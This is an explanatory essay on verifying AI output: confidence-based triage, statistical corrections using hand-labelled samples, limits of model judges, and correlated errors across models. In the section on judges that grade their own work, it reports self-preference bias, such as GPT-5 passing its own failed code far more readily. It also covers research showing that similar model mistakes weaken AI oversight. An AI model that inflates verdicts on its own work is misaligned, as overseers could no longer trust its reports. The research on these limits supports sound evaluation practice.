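Even a model with a good record makes some errors, and a user would like to know which outputs contain them. Triage means checking the outputs most likely to be wrong and using the rest unchecked. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer and check the answers with the lowest confidence first.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and marks 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones as "certain". That makes 870 "certain" answers with 15 errors, and 130 others with 35 errors. A reviewer who checks only those 130 can catch 70% of the errors. If the model marked right and wrong answers as "certain" at the same rate (a ratio of 1), the reviewer might as well choose answers at random.

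Ahuja's tests produced 5,093 scored pieces of output across the same 72 combinations. Asking for citations and stated confidence cut the share a person had to check from 100% to 49%, and having the tools also check their own work cut it to 44%.

The drop from 100% to 49% probably overstates how well the models' stated confidence identified their errors. Under Ahuja's rule, a reviewer had to check everything from a tool that stated no confidence, however accurate it was. But these tools made no errors when copying defined fields from fund documents, so reviewers could have skipped much of that checking based on the tools' track record. When Ahuja chose the stopping points with hindsight, the share that needed checking for these tools fell to 37.5%.

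The confidence scores were also fairly weak. Ahuja measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one; chance would give 50%. The average was 63% for tools that cited sources and stated their confidence, and 65% for tools that also checked their own work. Ahuja set 70% as the minimum for useful confidence, and the "certain" label in the example above would score 80%.

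Choosing a stopping point also relies on a track record, because it assumes that a given level of confidence will be as reliable on new cases as it was on old ones. In hindsight, reviewers of the self-checking tools needed to read 47% of the output, but the stopping points from earlier cases covered only 44%. That may be why errors exceeded the limit in four of the 20 cases.

For summaries of real filings, the score was only 52%. A note in the brief that the model is "90% confident" in its choice of company gives the investor almost no reason to check that choice less carefully.

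## Checking a sample in order to use the whole

Triage is still a way of checking answers that the user may need individually. But much analysis produces a single number, such as the share of 10,000 documents that make a given claim. Some of the labels behind that share can be wrong, as long as the user knows how much the errors change it. The user can estimate this by checking a random sample of the labels.

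### Correcting a total from a sample

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 newspaper articles claim that immigration lowers wages. The true share is 30%. A model labels every article and gets 10% of them wrong at random, so it flags 2,700 of the 3,000 articles that make the claim and 700 of the 7,000 that don't. Its estimate is therefore 34%. Labeling more articles wouldn't correct the estimate, because the model would also flag about 34% of a million.

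*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove this error. People label a random sample of the articles, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its average over the rest. If people read 200 articles and find 15 that the model wrongly flagged and 5 that it missed, the model's count in the sample is 10 too high. That is 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 34 − 5 = 29%.

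If f is the model's label for an article (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Y is the human label, the estimate is

(average of f over the N unread articles) − (average of f − Y over the n read articles).

Its variance is

Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N.

The second term is tiny when there are thousands of unread articles, so the precision depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. With hand labels alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. Here Var(Y) is 0.21 and Var(f − Y) is 0.098, so using the model reduces the standard error from 3.2 percentage points to 2.3. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate is about two standard errors either way, or roughly 25% to 33%.

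About 980 of the 9,800 unread articles still have the wrong label, and nobody knows which. The interval is valid anyway, and it needs no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is. Survey statisticians used the same correction, called the difference estimator, long before language models existed.

The method depends on how the researcher chooses the sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues stress in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that the hand-labelled items must come from the same population as the rest. A researcher who reads the 200 shortest articles learns the model's error only on short articles. The model must also not have trained on the items used to correct it. When Song and colleagues broke this rule with data on house prices, the confidence intervals were too narrow. Adjusting a prompt until it fits the 200 hand labels, and then using those labels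 for the correction, would probably have a similar effect.

### How much the model adds

If the model is bad enough, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the hand labels alone. A program that flags 34% of articles at random would produce the same raw share as the good model, but its corrected estimate would have a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the hand labels alone.

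Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model a weight, λ:

(average of Y over the read articles) + λ × (average of f over the unread articles − average of f over the read articles).

If the model flags more of the read articles than of the unread ones, the sample probably contains too many articles that make the claim, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is

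λ = Cov(Y, f)/((1 + n/N) Var(f)).

For the model with 10% errors, λ is 0.73 and the standard error falls to 2.1 points. The random program's labels have no covariance with the human ones, so its λ is zero. The standard error then returns to 3.2 points, which means the program adds nothing. In practice the researcher has to estimate λ from the labels, so the estimate will rarely be exactly zero.

When the unread pool is very large, the variance of the tuned estimate is Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. With n hand labels, the estimate is then as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) hand labels without a model. In the example ρ is 0.77, so 200 hand labels with the model give the same precision as about 500 without it. The table shows other rates of random error, again with a true share of 30% and a very large pool.

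| Model's error rate | Model's raw share | What 200 hand labels are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.4% | 4,270 | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 32% | 915 | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 34% | 500 | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 38% | 295 | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 50% | 200 | 3.2 points |

Premise 3 holds that a user who can verify an output could have produced it with about the same effort. Reading all 10,000 articles at two minutes each would take 333 hours, and reading 200 takes less than seven. But the people who read those 200 could have estimated the share from them to within about six points without any model. Matching the precision they got with the model would have meant reading about 300 more articles, so the model saved about ten hours rather than 326. A model with 20% errors would have saved about three hours. Premise 3 is still false here, but the model contributes much less than the number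 of articles it labelled would suggest.

### The limit on what a model judge can save

AI developers face the same problem when they measure how often a new model answers correctly. Experts are expensive, so developers often have another model grade the answers and use a few expert grades to correct for its errors. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many expert grades this can save.

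Let b be the share of the new model's answers that are right, and let AG be the share of the judge's verdicts on those answers that match the truth. If

0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. This holds however many answers the judge grades. The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores, a random sample of expert grades and any unbiased method of correction.

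Suppose a new model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The model then gives 100 wrong answers, and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. By the formula above, each expert grade is then worth 1.8 grades without the judge. At worst, the judge passes every answer and saves no expert grades, like the model that classified every company as able to repay.

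On questions with two possible answers, AG is the judge's own accuracy. The limit therefore applies whenever the judge is no better at the questions than the model it grades, as is usual when an existing model grades a newer one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to a factor of four. A judge can thus save much more when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a judge given the cited page of the filing should make far fewer mistakes about a debt figure than the model that had to find the figure.

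Dorner and colleagues tested models as judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of expert grades only when leading models graded a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead helped somewhat. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) likewise recommends keeping a model's probabilities when people correct its labels.

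The same limit applies to rare claims. If only 10% of the newspaper articles made the claim about wages, 200 hand labels combined with a model that makes 10% random errors would give an estimate about as precise as 330 hand labels alone, not 500.

Skipping the expert grades can put models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge grading several models on two-option questions, where each model correctly answers every question the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. The models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, and on those the judge marks every right answer as wrong. It therefore ranks the models in the exact reverse of their true order.

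Reusing a correction estimated for another model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Using a shared correction in that subject led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

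### Uncorrected labels in social science

Researchers usually want to compare groups as well as estimate one share, and errors that cancel in the total may not cancel in the comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows this with a model that scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the groups is off by twice the size of either error.

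Suppose half of the 10,000 articles come from one newspaper and half from another, and 30% of each paper's articles make the claim. The model wrongly flags 3% of the first paper's articles and misses the claim in 3% of the second's. It is 97% accurate and gets the overall share right, but it reports 33% for the first paper and 27% for the second. This 6-point gap has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it would look almost certainly real in an ordinary significance test. Having the model label more articles would make the false finding look even more certain.

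Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often models' labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones. With labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18, 26% of the comparisons with no true difference were statistically significant, when the expected rate is 5%. The tests also missed 32% of the real differences and reversed the direction of another 4%. Labels assigned at random gave false findings only 8% of the time, because random errors don't favour one group.

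Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher who wanted a particular result could make 94% of the non-existent differences look statistically significant, and reverse 68% of the real ones, by choosing among the models and a few versions of the prompt.

Newer models probably make fewer labelling errors, but in this study accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some set-ups scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors can also be very large on contested subjects. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports that three models underestimated the share of texts opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points, and none of the four prompting strategies it tried fixed the problem for every model.

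Corrections that use hand labels reduced false findings, and one brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 labels. But corrected analyses missed many more real differences than uncorrected ones, with a miss rate 60 percentage points higher in some cases. On average, Baumann and colleagues reached the fewest wrong conclusions when they used 1,000 hand labels and no model, and even then about 20% were wrong.

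That finding is consistent with the mathematics of the tuned weight, which guarantees a result no worse than hand labels alone only for large samples. Baumann and colleagues also tested other correction methods. With few labels, the correction is itself a rough estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in exchange for a steadier estimate by assuming that the judge's error rates fall within plausible limits. This reduced the average squared error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when hand labels were scarcest.

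### Can the model replace a human annotator?

Some researchers would rather establish once that a model is good enough and then use its labels without correction. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

The researcher sets aside one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators, then repeats this for each annotator. The model gets a small allowance because people cost more, and each win must be statistically significant. The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried.

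The test is useful when nobody knows the correct labels, because it compares the model with people instead of with the truth. But Baumann and colleagues found that passing it did not guarantee correct conclusions from the labels. For example, the model that was 97% accurate on the two newspapers would probably agree with the annotators more often than they agree with each other, and so pass, but its labels would still create a difference between the newspapers. To compare the newspapers, a researcher needs hand labels from both to check whether the model's errors differ between them.

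### Choosing which items people audit

A simple random sample can waste much of the readers' time, especially when the claim is rare. As with the lawyer's search of 40,000 documents, the hard part is measuring what the model missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that most of the unflagged items in a random sample will be ones the model classified correctly. Suppose the model flags 300 of the 10,000 articles and misses 100 others that make the claim. A random sample of 200 of the 9,700 unflagged articles will contain two misses on average, and about one time in eight it will contain none. Each miss found also adds nearly 50 articles to the estimate of the total missed, so the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next.

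In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) direct readers to the items whose human labels are hardest to predict. After an initial random batch, their method uses the model's outputs and the labels collected so far to estimate the standard deviation of each new item's human label, and sets the item's chance of an audit in proportion to it. If people would say yes to half of the articles of a certain kind, the standard deviation is 0.5. If they would say yes to only 2%, it is 0.14, so an article of that kind is about a quarter as likely to go to a reader.

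Such a sample is no longer representative, so the method weights each audited article by the inverse of its chance of selection. An article with a one-in-fifty chance, for example, counts fifty times. Every article must have some chance of an audit. Otherwise the readers would never see the mistakes the model made confidently, and weighting could not correct for them.

The method also lets researchers stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. With an ordinary interval, checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks good makes the stated confidence too high. Gao and colleagues' intervals are wide enough to stay valid whenever the researchers stop.

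They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. It needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. That saves about a fifth of the labels, but people still have to judge hundreds of items.

### What a sample can't show

All these methods treat the human labels as ground truth. If the readers misunderstand the claim about wages, the correction will move the estimate towards their misunderstanding.

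A valid total also doesn't show that any particular item is correct. Of the 3,400 articles flagged by the model with 10% errors, 700 don't make the claim, so an unread flagged article has a 21% chance of being a mistake. A researcher who wants to quote one as an example has to read it. The same applies to the nine figures in the investor's brief, because the investor uses each one separately and knowing their average error wouldn't help.

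Sampling is also poor at catching rare but disastrous errors. Suppose a model extracts the long-term debt from 10,000 company filings for an analyst to add up. One company reports in thousands where the others report in millions, and the model overstates its debt a thousandfold. A random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including that filing. Otherwise, the correction misses the error and the interval doesn't reflect it. The analyst can reduce this risk by checking the fifty largest figures in full and sampling the rest, but would probably still miss a huge debt that the model had recorded as a tiny one.

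## When a second check is independent of the first

Reading even a sample of outputs takes hours, so many users ask a model to check them. They paste the brief into a second chatbot, or ask the first one whether it is sure. This helps whenever it finds a real error. If the checker finds nothing wrong, the user needs to know how likely it was to notice a mistake the first model made.

### What two checkers both miss

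Two checkers have independent errors if one missing a fault makes it no likelier that the other misses it too. Suppose each misses a share p of the faults, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults (p = 10%) and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both, because the second checker misses 55% of the faults that the first missed. At ρ = 1 they miss the same 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

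Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never confer, because both may find the same faults hard. Suppose that out of 100 faults, 80 are easy and both checkers always catch them, while 20 are hard and each checker misses half of them at random. Each checker then misses ten faults, and on average both miss the same five. If their misses were independent across all 100 faults, both would miss only one of the same faults on average.

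### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voting system uses the majority result. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two such programs and disconnected if they disagreed. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

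Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and was then compared on a million more with a reference program that had already passed several million.

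Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. For example, three points in a line can form an angle of either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer tested for only one of these.

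Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers stressed that they had examined only whether versions fail independently. They had concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests, and at least two failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was again conceptual. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of 158 pairs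 of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which any two better programs could outvote. The shared faults were harder to remove, and some trios still failed on 419 inputs.

### How alike models' mistakes are

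Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. A user who treats agreement as confirmation would miss these shared errors, whereas two different wrong answers would at least show that one of the models was wrong.

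Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for pairs made by the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. The deviations of its two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, although that is one pair of models on 62 questions.

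Newer models still share many errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average error correlation of 0.46 between 15 models on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one, so the ρ of 0.5 used above is only slightly pessimistic. A larger group of 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. No vote, and no other way of choosing among their answers, could get those problems right. (An error in the answer key would look the same, so a few of the 17 may not be real failures.)

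Adding more checkers to a correlated panel soon stops helping. With k checkers and an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2. However many similar models joined, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. People had disagreed about many of these sentences, so models may share fewer errors on clearer questions.

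A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

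Taking the second model from a different company may help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text. With one reading method, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

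By the formula, if each checker misses 10% of faults, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share they both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the second checker's miss rate instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.9%. When a user chooses a second model, how good it is at this kind of check therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

### Judges that grade their own work

Models that grade answers may also favour their own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether outputs met criteria that a program could verify. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were right. The ratio was below 2 for most of the other judges. On simple writing instructions, such as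 avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a clear bias.

Some of this apparent favouritism arises because a judge that can't solve a problem may prefer any plausible wrong answer, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant in this comparison.

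The two explanations call for different remedies. Using another judge may help if the first favours its own style, but if the first can't answer the question correctly, its replacement has to be better at answering it or be given the source. Another judge may not be neutral either, since Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

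Researchers disagree about whether hiding who wrote an answer helps. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges saw no labels, and that labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score regardless of who wrote it. But every medical judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Hiding the names is worth doing because it takes no effort, but it doesn't make a model an independent checker of its own work.

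### When a model can correct itself

Asking the same model again can catch a random slip, because the slip may not happen twice, but is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from something the model doesn't know. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two estimates from the same small model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for estimates from different models.

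Reconsidering can also do harm. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If a second look corrects five of its 20 wrong answers but spoils eight of its 80 right ones, its score falls to 77. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models' reasoning often got worse after they tried to correct it unaided, and in which apparent improvements vanished when the researchers removed outside feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that a model's own feedback can't supply knowledge it lacks. The effect of a second look may differ between tasks, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues, so a user can't assume that it will help or that it will hurt.

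Spending more on such checks doesn't reliably improve them. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-criticism, criticism by a larger model, voting, debate and outside judges. A single check could cost up to 53 times as much as running the model without one. The more expensive checks were not always more accurate, and some made the results worse. In Ahuja's tests, self-checking only slightly reduced how much people had to review.

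A model does better when something outside it can contradict its first answer. If ChatGPT had rechecked its multiplication for hauleth's six-character codes, it would have got the same answer and still missed the duplicates. A short program written by ChatGPT to draw ten million random codes would have found thousands of duplicates, even if the model had not known about the birthday problem.

A different view of the evidence can help for the same reason. A model that has taken a figure from a summary can open the full filing, or extract the figure again in a new conversation that doesn't include its first answer. The new conversation removes the pressure to agree with that answer, but if the model misunderstands the table, it will probably misread it again.

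Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that needs no answer key. The analyst asks each model about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept that company A has more debt than company B, and both also accept that it has less, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

### Drawing answers until one passes

Some users generate many answers and keep one that a checker accepts. This works well with a sound checker such as Lean's kernel, which should reject every false proof no matter how many the model writes. If the checker is imperfect, each additional wrong answer raises the chance that it accepts one.

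Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and, at random, 10% of wrong ones. If the model can't answer the question, all of its answers are wrong. The chance that at least one passes is 10% after one attempt, 65% after ten and 99% after 44. A user who keeps trying until something passes will always end up with a wrong answer that looks verified. To keep the chance that any wrong answer passes to 5% over 100 attempts, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 2,000.

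The number of attempts is also evidence of whether an accepted answer is right. Suppose the model can't answer half of the user's questions and gets the other half right 50% of the time, and the checker passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. An answer that passes on the first attempt is right 77% of the time. One that passes on the tenth, after nine rejections, is right only about 1% of the time, because nine rejections almost always mean the model can't answer the question. Someone who sees only the accepted answer can't tell these cases apart.

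Checkers tend to accept particular kinds of error, so a long search for an output that passes will find errors of those kinds. If the checker shares the model's misconceptions, this may take only a few tries. The user can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how many outputs to allow, and by testing the accepted one with a second check that played no part in choosing it. An investor who keeps asking for a new brief until another chatbot approves one has set no limit and run no second check.

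### Which checks are most independent

A deterministic test, meaning a program that applies a fixed rule, is usually the most independent check. A script that adds up the revenues of a company's divisions and compares the sum with its reported revenue relies on arithmetic, not on an understanding of the company that could be wrong. But it checks only what its rule covers, and if a model wrote it, it may contain the model's misunderstanding.

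The original source comes next because it contains evidence that neither model produced. A reader can still misread it, and the source can be wrong.

A different method comes next, as with the simulated codes. Its value depends on how different it is. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programming tasks into formal languages. Two wrong translations had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time when they were in the same language and 21.9% of the time when they were in different languages. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. Ron and colleagues' agents wrote in three programming languages but still made the same mistake about circles in all three.

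Checking with a different model is less independent, and running the same model again is the least independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain that independent failures would have given.

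This order is only a guide. A strong model that reads the filing may well be a better checker than a careless person who reads it. A different method doesn't help if it starts from the same wrong figure.

### Four errors in the brief

Suppose the investor's brief gives the first company's revenue for the wrong year. Annual filings usually print the previous year's figure beside the current one, so the wrong number appears on the cited page. A script that only checks that the number is on that page would pass it, and a second model could easily read the same wrong column. The check has to match the number to its year, either by eye or by looking up the company, item and year in a database of filings.

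If the model confused two companies with similar names, its link may lead to the other company's filing, where the number, year and page all match the model's answer. An investor who follows the link will accept the wrong figure unless they notice the name on the cover. It is safer to look up the company on the regulator's website and find the filing there.

A program can detect a fabricated citation without a second model by checking whether the document exists and whether the quoted words appear in it. A chatbot that can't open the document can judge only whether the reference looks plausible, and invented references usually look plausible.

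The last error is a flawed inference, such as calling the company with the least debt the soundest when all of that debt falls due next month. The earlier checks miss it because the figures and citations are right. A second model given only the brief also lacks the due date and may well agree with the ranking. It needs the notes on when each company must repay its debts, and a different question, such as whether each company will have enough cash to meet its payments over the next year. The answer would expose this mistake, although a credit analyst might still dispute the new ranking.

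## How well people check AI output

A second model can miss the same mistakes as the first, so a person often has to do the final check. The formulas for review time assume that a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. Researchers test this by giving people incorrect AI answers and counting how many people accept them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An investor makes an error of commission by copying a wrong debt figure from the brief, and an error of omission by overlooking a lawsuit because the brief leaves it out.

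*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on errors of commission with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Simple addition shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

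In the first experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the problems and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than those working alone.

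The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered overall accuracy by 14 points. If that whole loss came from the problems on which people consulted it, accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points. Many of these participants could probably have verified the answer, in the sense of premise 1, but didn't.

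Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice.

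The drop on the three altered cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

### Experience, effort and realistic work

Experienced people catch more AI errors than inexperienced people do, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very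 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Other studies of experts have found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support in 560 assessments of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched from their initial verdict to the AI's in only 67 cases. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right verdict with a wrong one in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments. That 7% isn't comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, because it also counts assessments where the AI was right.

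*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earn more by finishing quickly. Part of the bias in laboratory studies may therefore arise because participants have little reason to check.

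How well people check also depends on how much effort it takes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to corroborate. Some of this could be sensible, since under Lijo's formula people should also check less when each check takes too long to be worthwhile. But it means that people check least where premise 2 depends most on their checking.

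Survey results look better. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. About 92% of those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers said they verified outputs, compared with 81% of the others. But these figures include anyone who reported verifying at all, so they are weak evidence of how many errors people catch.

In these experiments, the AI was wrong in about 30% to 50% of the cases that mattered, far more often than a good model is on many tasks. A better model would mislead people less often, but it would also give them less reason to stay alert, so they could catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did in the experiments.

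### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

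People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 69% accurate, so they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its advice. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 photographs.

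Suppose a model's accuracy is a, and a reviewer corrects a share y of its wrong answers but spoils a share x of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)y > ax.

If a model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer fixes 2.5 answers per hundred. Wrongly changing 2.6% of the right answers would cancel that gain. The more accurate the model, the fewer false alarms the reviewer can raise before the review does more harm than good. An investor comparing a debt figure with a filing should raise hardly any, but someone judging a hotel review by its tone will probably raise many, because they have nothing to compare it with.

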